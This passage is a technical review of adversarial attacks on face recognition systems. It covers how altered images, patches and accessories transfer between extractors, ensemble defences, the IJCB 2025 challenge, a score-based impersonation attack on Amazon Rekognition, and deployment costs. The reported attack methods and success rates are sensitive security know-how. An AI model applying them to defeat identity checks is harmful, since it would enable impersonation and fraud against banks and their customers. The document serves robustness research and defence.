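In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) found a large gap of this kind between two CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The two networks' representations of ordinary images had a CKA similarity of 0.967. The researchers then altered random noise until one network represented it almost exactly like a given photograph. If the other network relied on the same features, it should also have represented the altered noise like the photograph. But the CKA between that network's representations of the photographs and of the altered noise was only 0.56 to 0.61, depending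 on which network was used to alter the noise.

Adversarial training raised this second measure to between 0.93 and 0.94. Similarity on ordinary images, the usual measure, fell slightly to 0.937, so it did not reflect the large change in how the networks respond to artificial images. Because the artificial images were not small alterations of photographs, the experiment does not show how often an attack within a budget would transfer.

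Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, came closer to an attack by altering a photograph of one class until a network represented it like a photograph of another. This is the impersonation attack with no limit on the size of the change, though for ordinarily trained networks the altered photograph still looked almost exactly like the original. On three datasets, networks with stronger adversarial training responded more similarly to these images. On ordinary photographs, their representations became consistently more similar on only one of the three datasets, and their predictions agreed less often.

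This fits the finding by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues that making each network more robust can make attacks transfer between them more often. But agreement between robust networks does not always indicate a shared weakness. The images that Klabunde and colleagues made against robust networks visibly contained parts of the target, such as a fish's fins, so the networks may have recognised what was there.

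A fitted map can also hide differences. Researchers sometimes join the first half of one network to the second half of another with a small trainable layer, and treat a working hybrid as a sign that the networks are similar. Such hybrids can work even if the two networks use different visual cues. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, instead trained the joining layer on artificial images that the first network represents like real ones, then tested the hybrid on real images. This exposed the different cues and showed that robust and ordinary networks are less alike than earlier studies had suggested.

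Evidence that directly links similarity to transfer is weak. Klause and Bunzel found no attack whose transfer success correlated consistently with CKA across their 20 classifiers. The accuracy of their decision tree, mentioned earlier, is also weak evidence of a link. Besides similarity, the tree received the number of layers in each network, which could help it identify the network. The attacks it predicted well transferred about 92% to 94% of the time, with a standard deviation of about three points, so always guessing 93% would also have been fairly accurate.

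### Attacks on pixels and attacks on representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, whereas attacks on its internal representation usually do not. This seems at first to favor ensembles. The paper proves the result for two networks that compute the same output from different representations. The first computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, and the second applies the weights $Q^{\top}w$ to the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix.

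Any change to the pixels affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the representation, the first output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$. When $Q$ is a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the second output changes on average by only about 3.5% as much as the first, and the change is as likely to hurt the attacker as to help.

In experiments on ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in random seed, pixel attacks worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks they had not targeted. Attacks on internal layers mostly failed to transfer. In language models, attacks on internal representations did transfer between variants fine-tuned from the same original model. The variants' representations still pointed in nearly the same directions.

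An attack on a face extractor changes pixels to alter the embedding. In Gupta and colleagues' terms, this is an attack on the input, the kind that can transfer. Unrelated embedding directions therefore give a face ensemble no protection against altered photographs. They would hinder only an attacker who could tamper with embeddings inside the system, and even that attacker could fit a map between the two extractors and use it to convert $\delta$ into $Q^{-1}\delta$.

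### A measurement that would decide

A direct test would use the same maps on altered faces. One fits $M$ on ordinary photographs and then crafts an adversarial image $x'$ against extractor A alone. The quantity to measure is the cosine between $Mf_A(x')$ and $f_B(x')$, compared with its usual value on ordinary photographs. There are three typical outcomes:

| B's embedding of the altered image | Match between the extractors | Impersonation transfers | Dodging transfers |
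|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the same way as A's | survives | yes | yes |
| Stays where it was | breaks | no | no |
| Moves in an unrelated direction | breaks | no | yes |

A broken match therefore helps against impersonation but not necessarily against dodging. Counting successful transfers would show whether B crossed its threshold, but not how far or in which direction its embedding moved.

The experiment would need a control with random noise of the same size, to test whether the map fails on any unusual image or only on adversarial ones. The experimenter should also report how far A's embedding moved, because if neither embedding moves, the embeddings will still match even though the attack hasn't transferred. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that adversarial images change the representations of ordinarily trained networks markedly but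 those of adversarially trained networks much less.

Nobody seems to have published this measurement for face extractors, and Rubab and colleagues list adversarial attacks as future work. One reason to expect an imperfect match is that the attention maps in the RobFR benchmark differ between face models. Like a transfer matrix, the measurement would describe only attacks on a single extractor, so the experimenter would also have to test a joint attack on both extractors.

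## Tests of how attacks transfer between face recognition models

Since 2020, several groups have tested whether images altered to fool one face recognition model also fool others. They mostly report a separate success rate for each attacked model. These rates show what makes transfer harder, but not how often one image fools several models at once.

### Fifteen extractors attacked from one another

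In the RobFR benchmark, Yang and colleagues used each of fifteen extractors in turn as the surrogate and tried the altered images on the other fourteen. They tested both dodging and impersonation, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. This limit is generous, since an attacker with full knowledge of a model needed a median change of only 0.8 to 1.8 steps, depending on the model and the goal.

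The selection of models separates the influence of architecture from that of loss fairly well. Six extractors have different architectures but the same loss, and five have the same architecture but different losses. The remaining four are public models, including FaceNet and ArcFace.

Attacks transferred well within a family of architectures. Small networks designed for phones were easily fooled by attack images made on other models, possibly because many of them use the same building block, the residual unit. Attacks also transferred well among models whose losses add a margin, as ArcFace's does. This is weaker evidence about losses than it seems, because two of the losses have the same formula and the models have the same or closely related architectures.

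Images made on FaceNet were the least likely to fool other models. Attacks on FaceNet itself worked well enough, since only one of the other fourteen models needed a smaller median change for dodging. FaceNet therefore seems to have different weaknesses rather than fewer. It differs from most of the other models both in its Inception-type network and in learning from triplets of photographs instead of class vectors, so the benchmark cannot show which difference matters. Yang and colleagues suggest that varying architectures and losses would restrict transfer, but they did not build an ensemble that way.

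They also sent attack images made on four public models to two commercial services whose architecture and training data they did not know. Against Microsoft's service, 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts succeeded. Tencent's service resisted better, but they considered it too unreliable for security-critical use. The Microsoft result shows that an unknown system can still share most of a public model's weaknesses.

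### What a robust member costs

In the same benchmark, standard adversarial training of a single extractor raised the median change needed to about 10 steps per pixel value, roughly six to thirteen times as much as for the undefended models. Its accuracy on unaltered LFW pairs was 91.3%, whereas thirteen of the fifteen undefended models exceeded 99%. Versions that combined adversarial training with margin losses were even less accurate, at 85.0% to 88.9%.

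Adversarial training raised the Euclidean size of the change needed by a smaller factor, between 2.6 and 5.8. Under the linear model, matching that would take an ensemble of 7 to 33 ordinary members with perpendicular gradients. The attacks ran for only 20 steps, and longer attacks might shrink these factors. But the factors are large enough to suggest that a few diverse members cannot replace adversarial training against an attacker with full knowledge.

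However, an extractor that loses this much accuracy is a poor basis for a login system, since it misjudges nearly nine pairs in a hundred even at its best threshold and on fairly easy photographs. Combining several such extractors might recover some accuracy, as it did for DVERGE's image classifiers, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### Knowing the architecture or the training data

*FaceSec* (2021) compared attackers who knew a system's training data, its architecture, both or neither. The main targets were five classifiers that each distinguished 100 people. Attackers who did not know the architecture used the other four architectures together as surrogates. The table gives the share of dodging attempts that succeeded, averaged over the five targets.

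| Alteration | Knows neither | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint change to the whole face | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Eyeglass frames | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers on cheeks and forehead | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Coloured pattern on a face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |

Knowing the architecture helped most in the sticker attack on FaceNet, which succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture and 1% of the time when the attacker knew only the training data.

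The design exaggerates this contrast. Attackers who did not know the training data used other photographs of the same 100 people, so they were missing little information. Each classifier also started from the weights of a public extractor with the same architecture, and an attacker who knew the architecture apparently started from the same weights. If so, part of that attacker's advantage came from the shared weights. This is a reason not to fine-tune several ensemble members from one public model. The earlier experiment with students of a shared teacher supports the same conclusion.

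Faint changes to the whole face were an exception. They succeeded against the three ArcFace networks 81% to 87% of the time, even when the attacker knew nothing about the target. The surrogates for each ArcFace network included the other two, which may explain some of this success. But 83% of attacks on FaceNet also succeeded, although its surrogates included no closely related network. The isolation of FaceNet in RobFR therefore does not hold in every setting.

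*FaceSec* also includes attacks on two extractors made without any knowledge of the system. Eyeglass frames succeeded 79% of the time against VGGFace, an older public model, and 54% against FaceNet, compared with 23% and 13% against the corresponding classifiers. Faint changes succeeded 26% and 55% of the time, less often than against the classifiers. Covering part of a face lowers its similarity to an enrolled photograph whatever the pattern, and the experiment did not test plain frames or stickers for comparison. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from covering the face rather than from the adversarial pattern.

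Both studies suggest choosing ensemble members from different architecture families, with separately trained weights, before varying the training data. Neither study tested an ensemble built this way. Kariyappa and Qureshi's experiment on image classifiers is a reason for caution, because mixing architectures gave almost no protection once the attacker's surrogate models had the same mix.

A further result in *FaceSec* suggests that models can also differ in which accessories they resist. The researchers retrained the classifiers on faces with adversarial rectangles pasted over them. The retrained VGGFace model then withstood frames and stickers on more than 70% of photographs but remained very vulnerable to patterned masks. FaceNet improved most against masks, with the attack success rate falling from 100% to 24%, and much less against frames and stickers. A system that recognised a person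 whenever either model did might resist dodging with any of these accessories, but it would also accept any impersonator who fooled just one model.

### Attackers diversify too

An attack made on a single surrogate usually loses much of its strength on other models. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports large gaps between direct and transferred attacks on face recognition at every noise level tested. The loss can be small when the models are similar. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), an attack made on ArcFace lowered the cosine similarity by an average of 0.98 or 0.99 on three other margin-loss models, enough to take a perfect score of 1 to nearly 0.

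Attackers can reduce the gap by using varied surrogates, as the analysis by Yao and colleagues would predict. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2025), Zhou, Yin and colleagues started from one small public extractor, MobileFace. They trained further versions of it, some from its existing weights and some from random ones, and attacked all the versions together. Their full method also makes the surrogates harder to fool during the attack. The attacks aimed at impersonation, changed each pixel value by up to 10 steps, and were tested at thresholds set for one false match in 1,000. The table gives success rates on LFW.

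| Images made on MobileFace | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | Four adversarially trained models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single surrogate | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| Best earlier attack | 18.4% | 97.3% | 32.9% | 19.4% |
| Varied surrogates | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% | 32.9% |
| Full method | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% | 59.0% |

The images fooled FaceNet 90.8% of the time, even though its architecture is very different from the one all the surrogates shared. Varying the weights alone raised the rate from 7.5% to 67.9%. The rate also depended on the number of versions, and was 33.6% with only three. The retraining used additional face photographs, so the new data may also have contributed.

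The table also shows that a model's architecture family predicts transfer poorly. IR152 and IRSE50 are both deep residual networks, but adversarial images made on a single MobileFace model fooled one of them 5.3% of the time and the other 73.4%. A designer who chose ensemble members by architecture alone could easily pick the wrong one.

Attacks made on FaceNet also transferred to other models. Zhou and colleagues used FaceNet as the surrogate to make adversarial images and tested them on six models trained with other losses. An earlier attack succeeded 57% to 70% of the time, and their own succeeded 77% to 89% of the time. With MobileFace as the surrogate, the same earlier attack succeeded against FaceNet only 9.5% of the time. Transfer can evidently be much easier in one direction than in the other, so a test in one direction is not enough to show that two ensemble members are different.

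### Three surrogates and a fourth victim

Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *Adv-TGD*, used a different kind of surrogate diversity. They attacked three extractors with different architectures together and tested the images on a held-out fourth. Their method redraws parts of the face with an image generator, so its changes are not limited to faint noise. They matched 1,000 photographs from each of two datasets with five target people. The table compares their results on one dataset, CelebA-HQ, with those of older methods.

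| Method | IR152 | IRSE50 | MobileFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 2.1% | 5.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| TI-DIM (2019), noise | 34.1% | 60.5% | 51.3% | 13.3% |
| TIP-IM (2021), noise | 40.0% | 55.6% | 48.1% | 37.9% |
| P3-Mask (2024), noise | 71.3% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 58.4% |
| DiffAIM (2025), generated make-up | 80.6% | 90.4% | 93.1% | 64.1% |
| Adv-TGD (2026), redrawn face | 90.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% | 63.4% |

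On the other dataset, the oldest method again did far worse against FaceNet (14.3%) than against IRSE50 (63.9%). Newer methods have only slightly narrowed the gap between FaceNet and the average for the other three models. From TI-DIM to Adv-TGD, success rose from 13% to 63% against FaceNet and from 49% to 94% on average against the others, so the gap shrank from about 35 percentage points to about 30. The 2026 method did slightly worse against FaceNet than the 2025 one.

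FaceNet may resist transferred attacks better because of which models serve as surrogates. When FaceNet is the victim, the surrogates are IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace, and the transfer rates suggest that these three are more like one another than like FaceNet. When one of the three is the victim, the attacker has the other two as surrogates. FaceNet's advantage may therefore last only until attackers add a similar network to their surrogates. A defender who wants an unusual ensemble member would do better to train one privately than to use one that attackers can also download.

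Not all these successes are evidence of shared weaknesses. Ahmadieh and Karimian report that their changes affect facial structure, such as the shape of the jaw. If the redrawn face looks more like the target, even an ideal extractor would give it a higher score, and no choice of ensemble members would help. The thresholds were also loose, at one false match in 100, and even unaltered photographs passed as the target 13.6% of the time with MobileFace. At a stricter threshold, such as a bank's, all the rates in the table would be lower.

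### Strong against one alteration, weak against another

In September 2025, a printed patch appeared to transfer strongly from ArcFace to FaceNet. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a grey forehead pattern that makes a person unrecognisable to ArcFace. They used only ArcFace's similarity scores to design it, then tested it on other models. The results on LFW include two comparisons that *FaceSec* lacks.

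| Covering the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| A stranger's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Optimised patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

Most of the apparent transfer to FaceNet comes from FaceNet's sensitivity to a covered forehead. An unoptimised strip of forehead from a stranger's photograph caused 68.2% of FaceNet's comparisons to fail. The optimised patch added 18 points on FaceNet, compared with 75 on ArcFace. A coloured version of the patch still defeated ArcFace in 70.1% of cases but FaceNet in only 58.2%, a lower rate than with the unoptimised strip.

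Ten people also wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%, depending on the lighting and the comparison database. The test did not include an unoptimised patch for comparison, so its results cannot separate the effect of transfer from the effect of covering part of the face.

These results suggest that FaceNet would be a poor addition to an ensemble meant to stop someone with a covered forehead, even though faint noise often fails to transfer to it. Zhang and Sun (2025) found a similar reversal in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*. Of the nine systems they tested, which had different architectures, one was among the most robust to changes of pose but among the least robust to adversarial glasses.

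The RobFace test suite relies on attacks transferring between systems. Its altered images were made on one system, and between 1,251 and 3,360 were then selected for each of eight kinds of alteration, using the known robustness of five systems as a guide. A system's accuracy on these fixed images provides an estimate of how well it would resist a direct attack. Across all nine systems, the estimates correlated with the results of direct attacks at 0.90 to 0.99, and running the suite was about 200 times faster.

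This suggests that altered images transfer between quite different architectures often enough to rank systems not used in the selection. But only four of the nine systems were new to the selection, and a correlation over four points can change a lot by chance. When the researchers left out two terms that stabilise the selection, the correlation for glasses on the new systems fell to −0.83.

An ensemble designer could use such a suite to rank the candidate models separately and also to count how many images fool two or three of them, since every candidate is tested on the same images. Zhang and Sun do not report these overlaps. A joint attack on the ensemble would still need a separate test.

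### Different crops of the same face

Ensemble members could also differ in how they prepare the photograph. Croft, Du and colleagues tested this effect in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025). They used the same ArcFace model for the attacker and the victim, and varied only the face detector, which decides where to crop, and the resizing method. They ran three dodging attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities.

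When the attacker and the target used the same face detector, at least 99% of attacks succeeded. With different detectors, the success rate fell as low as 22%, but it was still 90% or more in 73 of the 126 combinations of attack and mismatched detectors. Three of the seven detectors crop faces so similarly that at least 98% of attacks transferred between them. The resizing method made little difference.

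The largest drop in success rate probably comes partly from differences in thresholds. Images from one attack had an average cosine similarity to the original photograph of 0.39 with the OpenCV detector and 0.56 with Dlib. The attack moved the embedding further with OpenCV, yet it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with 96% with Dlib. Each system has its own threshold, and the OpenCV system evidently accepts much lower scores as a match. The cosine similarities are therefore more informative here than the success rates. The average similarity was −0.58 when the detectors matched and between −0.01 and 0.57 with the six other detectors, so a different crop usually undoes much of the attack.

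Attackers can also design attacks to work across several face detectors. When Croft and colleagues did this, success against the OpenCV system rose from between 66% and 84% to about 90%, and success against every other system was at least 97%. These detectors came from the same software collection as the tested systems, so the experiment does not show how well the attacks would work against an unfamiliar way of cropping the face.

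Giving each ensemble member its own detector would take little extra computation, and an attacker could no longer dodge all the members by disabling one shared detector. Nobody seems to have tested this. Each extractor would have to recognise people well in its own crop, and a joint attack could include all the crops. In a related test of a single extractor in the RobFR benchmark, randomly resizing and padding the image raised the median change needed for dodging to 4.6 steps, compared with 1.1 to 1.8 for the undefended models, while accuracy remained at 99.4%. An attack that averaged over many random versions of the image would probably need a smaller change.

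### When transfer cancels the gain

None of these studies measured an ensemble, but some of the published rates set limits on what one could gain. Zhou and colleagues tried the same altered images on IR152, IRSE50 and FaceNet. Suppose that a system used all three as members, each with its own threshold. Their full method fools the members on 67.7%, 98.2% and 90.8% of attempts. Even if the failures overlap as little as possible, it must fool all three on

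$$67.7+98.2+90.8-200=56.7\%$$

of attempts, and it cannot fool all three on more than 67.7%. Similar arithmetic gives the other ranges in the table, which are calculations and not test results.

| Attack and members | Most resistant member alone | All three must accept | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier attack, ordinary members | 18% | 0–18% | 30–51% |
| Full method, ordinary members | 68% | 57–68% | 89–100% |
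| Full method, adversarially trained members | 43% | 0–43% | 32–82% |

Against either attack, a majority vote among the ordinary members would be easier to fool than IR152 alone, however little their failures overlap, because the two weaker members can outvote it. Requiring all three to accept an image avoids this, but would lower the newer attack's success rate by at most 11 points compared with IR152 alone. Adversarially trained members leave much more room for a gain, because each still rejects a substantial share of the altered images. The actual gain depends on how much their failures overlap, which cannot be determined from the success rates against each member separately.

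An ensemble loses its advantage over its best member once an attack fools nearly every member nearly every time, and under majority voting it can lose it much earlier. Attackers get closer to this point by including a surrogate model similar to each member, varying the surrogates enough to fool dissimilar members too, or preparing the attack for all the crops the members use. Using different architectures, losses and crops each makes this harder, but newer attacks have overcome much of the protection from different architectures without any access to the victim.

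If every model in the ensemble must accept a match, a dodging attack only has to fool one of them, so it doesn't need to transfer. Adding FaceNet to such an ensemble might stop some impersonators, but it would also make dodging easier for anyone with a covered forehead.

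## Competitions and commercial services

In most of the transfer tests above, the researchers who made the attacks also chose the models to attack. But in a 2025 competition for the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB), the Portuguese company Youverse and the University of Coimbra prepared the altered photographs, and outside teams submitted systems without knowing which attacks they would face.

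### The IJCB 2025 challenge

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with two tracks. In the detection track, teams had to identify altered images, and in the resilience track, they had to recognise people despite the alterations. The teams received training photographs with examples of ten attacks. The hidden test used four attacks, three of them new to the teams. It included 44,000 dodging attempts and 220,000 impersonation attempts on good-quality photographs like those in visa applications.

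Two of the four attacks used ArcFace as a surrogate. One concentrates its changes in small patches, and the other averages gradients over several rescaled copies of the image. The remaining two, used only for dodging, involve no model and leave visible marks. One draws a grid of black lines over the face, and the other corrupts the most significant bits of the pixel values.

The organisers ranked the resilience entries by

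$$\text{score}=(1-\mathrm{EER})\,(1-\mathrm{ASR}),$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. EER is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. A system that scored pairs at random would have 50% for both and a score of 0.25.

Three teams submitted four resilience entries. The winning entry blurred each photograph slightly before extracting the embedding with a FaceNet model. The second team cleaned the photograph with an image restoration network and passed it to IR-SE50, a residual network. This team's two entries were nearly identical, and the table shows the better one. The third team used adversarial training.

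| Equal error rate | FaceNet with blur | Restoration and IR-SE50 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Dodging, black grid | 24.2% | 30.1% | 42.8% |
| Dodging, corrupted bits | 22.9% | 50.7% | 55.5% |
| Dodging, patches | 11.7% | 16.7% | 39.7% |
| Dodging, rescaled copies | 6.5% | 15.0% | 39.8% |
| Impersonation, patches | 7.1% | 13.0% | 41.1% |
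| Impersonation, rescaled copies | 4.5% | 12.5% | 41.2% |
| **Overall score** | **0.5123** | **0.4239** | **0.2393** |

The adversarially trained entry did slightly worse than random scoring would have. But this is weak evidence against adversarial training, because the entry could hardly recognise unaltered faces. Even if the attacks had had no effect, its score at the equal-error-rate threshold would have been about $0.608^2=0.37$, well below the winner's.

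### What the blur contributed

Tremoço and colleagues call the blur remarkably effective against one of the attacks, but the competition results don't isolate its effect from that of the rest of the winning system. The winner was by far the most accurate entry on unaltered faces, which raises both factors of the score. It also had a different architecture from the ArcFace surrogate, and FaceNet had already resisted transferred attacks unusually well in the RobFR benchmark. Its training data differed too. The organisers say all the models were trained only on the data provided, but also describe the winner as pretrained on another collection, CASIA-WebFace.

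The increases in error suggest that the blur does not explain the winner's result. Under all four attacks made on ArcFace, the winner's equal error rate rose by more than the second team's. For dodging with patches, the winner's rose by 7.6 points and the second team's by 3.7. These differences are only a rough guide because the two systems started from different error rates. The obvious control would have been the same FaceNet model without the blur.

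The impersonation attack with rescaled copies hardly worked against any team's system. It raised the winner's error rate by 0.4 percentage points and slightly lowered the second team's. Most, perhaps all, of its reported 10.9% success rate against the second team therefore comes from errors the system would have made anyway.

The black grid and the corrupted bits were far more effective. Against the winner, the grid succeeded in 71% of dodging attempts and the corrupted bits in 82%. Against the second team's entry, the corrupted bits succeeded in 99.95%. Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025) presents this weakness as its main finding. An ensemble would not obviously fix it, because these alterations hide or destroy part of the face, which makes recognition harder for every member, rather than exploiting a particular model.

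Tremoço and colleagues do not describe any of the resilience entries as an ensemble, so the competition offers no direct evidence about ensembles, though its data could provide some. Impersonation with patches succeeded in 19.8% of attempts against the first system and 13.9% against the second. If both systems had to accept, impersonation with patches would succeed between 0% and 13.9% of the time, and dodging with patches between 41% and 68%. Every system judged the same images, so the organisers could find the exact figures by counting how often both failed on the same image.

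### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

The organisers did not tailor the test images to the systems they were testing. An attacker who knew about the blur could apply it to the surrogate while crafting the image, and so find changes that still work after blurring. One of the ten training attacks already smooths its changes, but the hidden test did not include it. The attack success rates in the competition are therefore lower bounds on what an adaptive attacker could achieve, and how much higher the true rates are is unknown. ADP's published accuracy, which re-testing did not confirm, also came from a fixed procedure.

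An ensemble would probably look especially good in such a test, because images made on a single surrogate model don't test the ensemble against an attack on all its extractors at once. A second round, in which other teams attack the published entries with full knowledge of them, would be much more informative.

The same problem affects the detection track. The winning detector missed only 0.19% of altered images but flagged 3.5% of unaltered ones, which would use up most of NIST's recommended 5% maximum for false rejections. Another entry flagged only 0.43% of unaltered images and missed 8.7% of altered ones. None of the attacks tried to evade a detector.

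### Impersonation at Amazon's strictest recommended threshold

The competition's attackers never saw the systems' outputs, but commercial services often return a similarity score with every comparison, which an attacker can learn from. In an attack published in August 2026, Kim and colleagues at Hanyang University in Seoul used such scores against Amazon Rekognition. Rekognition returns a confidence score from 0 to 100 that two faces match. Its default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends at least 99 for law enforcement.

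At a threshold of 99, and with 100 queries per targeted identity, the attack succeeded for 92.8% of the faces from LFW and for 95.2% and 96.9% of those from two other standard sets. An earlier attack with the same number of queries succeeded for 0.33% of the LFW faces when the researchers repeated it. The new attack needs no knowledge of Amazon's model. It relies on the finding in *Canonical Face Embeddings* that separately trained extractors largely agree on how similar any two faces are.

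The researchers sent only image files to the service and did not attack any bank or airport that uses it. The submitted faces often looked unlike the target to people, so a human reviewer might have caught them. A liveness check might have stopped a printed version. Amazon does not appear to have responded publicly.

Kim and colleagues also attacked public extractors, at thresholds set for one false match in a million. The attack succeeded 89% and 85% of the time against two residual networks, but 33% of the time against a transformer that differed from the attackers' own model in architecture, loss and training data. The lower rate seems to be a benefit of diversity, but one comparison is not enough to tell which of the three differences produced it. Similarity to the attackers' model also can't be the whole explanation, because the attack succeeded only 77% of the time against that model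 itself. The researchers attribute this to how unevenly each extractor spreads faces over the sphere.

The attack succeeded only 0.13% of the time against an extractor trained to have a different geometry, using a method from *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*. This is their most encouraging result for defenders, but the attackers used the same surrogate throughout. If they trained a surrogate in the same way as the defence, the protection might shrink, as DVERGE's did.

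Kim and colleagues' results suggest that an ensemble would gain little robustness if its members shared a geometry, though they did not test one. Extractors that were exact rotated copies of each other would behave like a single extractor. Real extractors agree only approximately, so averaging would smooth out some of their peculiarities. This could even bring the service's scores closer to those of a public model and make the attack easier.

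In the earlier comparisons, agreement on ordinary photographs was only indirect evidence of shared adversarial examples. For an attack that exploits this agreement, the agreement is itself the weakness. Ensemble members with perpendicular gradients could still be vulnerable to such an attack if their embeddings of ordinary faces had the same geometry. An unusual extractor might help in an ensemble where all members must accept, though it would then provide most of the protection on its own.

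### What vendors and official testers disclose

Amazon has not published enough about Rekognition to show whether it is an ensemble. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a 2019 reply to an unrelated study of accuracy, mentions "multiple deep learning models", but these could be separate networks for finding a face and recognising it. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a service description current as of October 2024, says that the system converts each face into one "face vector". This vector could come from a single extractor or from several whose outputs are joined together.

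The same document attributes the service's robustness to large and varied training data, among other techniques. It does not mention adversarial examples, but it acknowledges that some users might try to fool an identity check. It suggests inspecting the images manually or requiring a high similarity score, such as 95, though the Hanyang results show that a high score alone is not enough.

It also cites an accuracy test by iBeta, an accredited laboratory. At a threshold of 95, the system correctly rejected at least 99.99988% of pairs showing different people in every demographic group, or no more than about 1.2 false matches per million. The Hanyang attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at a stricter threshold. The photographs and the model version may have differed, but that could not plausibly explain so large a gap. The results differ because iBeta tested accidental resemblance, while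 the Hanyang attack tested deliberate impersonation.

NIST runs the best-known independent tests of face recognition. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* explains that developers connect their software to a standard interface and submit it. According to Neurotechnology, a company that takes part, the current results for one-to-one verification list 451 developers' algorithms, with accuracy as the main measure and speed and memory use as additional ones. A developer could presumably submit several extractors as one program, and readers of the ranking would not be able to tell. NIST's separate programme, FATE, includes tests of whether software can detect a mask or a printed photograph. Tremoço and colleagues note that FATE does not explicitly address adversarial machine learning.

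The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 also covers such physical spoofs, which it calls presentation attacks. iBeta's *Amazon Rekognition PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2023) reports a test under this standard in which none of 750 spoofs got past Amazon's liveness check. If the attempts were independent, the success rate of such spoofs is below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the test examined only the liveness check, not the face matcher. A liveness check can correctly find that someone wearing patterned eyeglass frames is a live person without establishing who they are.

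Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the US Department of Homeland Security will extend its testing of remote identity checks to generated faces and documents. These pose a different threat from adversarial images, which only have to resemble the victim to the extractor, whereas a deepfake normally has to resemble the victim to a human viewer as well. A bank that wants to know how its matcher handles adversarial images, or whether three matchers would do better, will probably have to commission the test itself.

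A bank that buys its matchers as services also has fewer ways to combine them. Amazon returns similarity scores but not face vectors, so a customer can average scores or count votes but cannot average embeddings. Training ensemble members with shared class vectors, as Amada and colleagues did, and measuring gradient alignment directly both require control over the extractors.

### The running costs of three members

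Published measurements of the computing time and storage a face ensemble needs are hard to find, but both are easy to estimate. Suppose a bank with 10 million enrolled customers and a million logins a day uses an ensemble of three extractors. Finding and aligning a face takes 50 milliseconds on one machine, each extractor takes another 100, and each embedding has 512 numbers of four bytes. For each customer, the bank can store all three embeddings or only their average.

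| Cost | One extractor | Three, stored separately | Three, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine time per login | 150 ms | 350 ms | 350 ms |
| Machine time per day | 42 hours | 97 hours | 97 hours |
| Template per customer | 2,048 bytes | 6,144 bytes | 2,048 bytes |
| All templates | 20 GB | 61 GB | 20 GB |
| Machine time to replace one extractor | 417 hours | 417 hours | 694 hours |

The computing time less than triples because the members share one face detector. Giving each member its own detector, to vary the crops, would raise it to 450 milliseconds. That would still be within the limit for NIST's verification test, which rose from 1,000 to 1,500 milliseconds per feature extraction in 2020 (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023, *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)*). The members can also run in parallel on three machines, which shortens the wait but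 doesn't lower the cost.

The templates need little storage in all three cases. Their size matters more for identification, where the system compares the new face with everyone enrolled. A search through 10 million customers takes about 5 billion multiplications with one embedding per customer and 15 billion with three.

When the bank replaces a member, it has to process every enrolled photograph again, because the new extractor's embeddings are not comparable with the old one's. It runs only the new member if embeddings are stored separately, but if they are averaged, it also has to run the old member to subtract its contribution, which explains the higher figure in the table. If the members share class vectors, the bank can train a compatible replacement only if it kept those vectors, which engineers normally discard.

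Amazon's customers face a simpler version of this problem. AWS's *Managing face collections, faces, and users* explains that each collection of faces uses the newest model version available when the customer created it. To use a later version, a customer has to create a new collection and index the photographs again, according to an answer on AWS re:Post's *AWS Rekognition Algorithm Changes*. The customer who asked said that other vendors' upgrades also required re-enrolment, and worried about paying for every photograph. Kim and colleagues give Amazon's price for a comparison as a tenth of a cent. At that rate, indexing 10 million photographs again would cost $10,000.

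Kim and colleagues discuss two versions of Amazon's face model, which Amazon announced 19 months apart, in May 2022 and December 2023. If a bank replaced each model in a three-model ensemble every 19 months, at staggered times, it would have to re-enrol its customers about every six months. Each replacement would also alter the distribution of scores, so the bank would have to reset its thresholds and repeat its joint attack tests.

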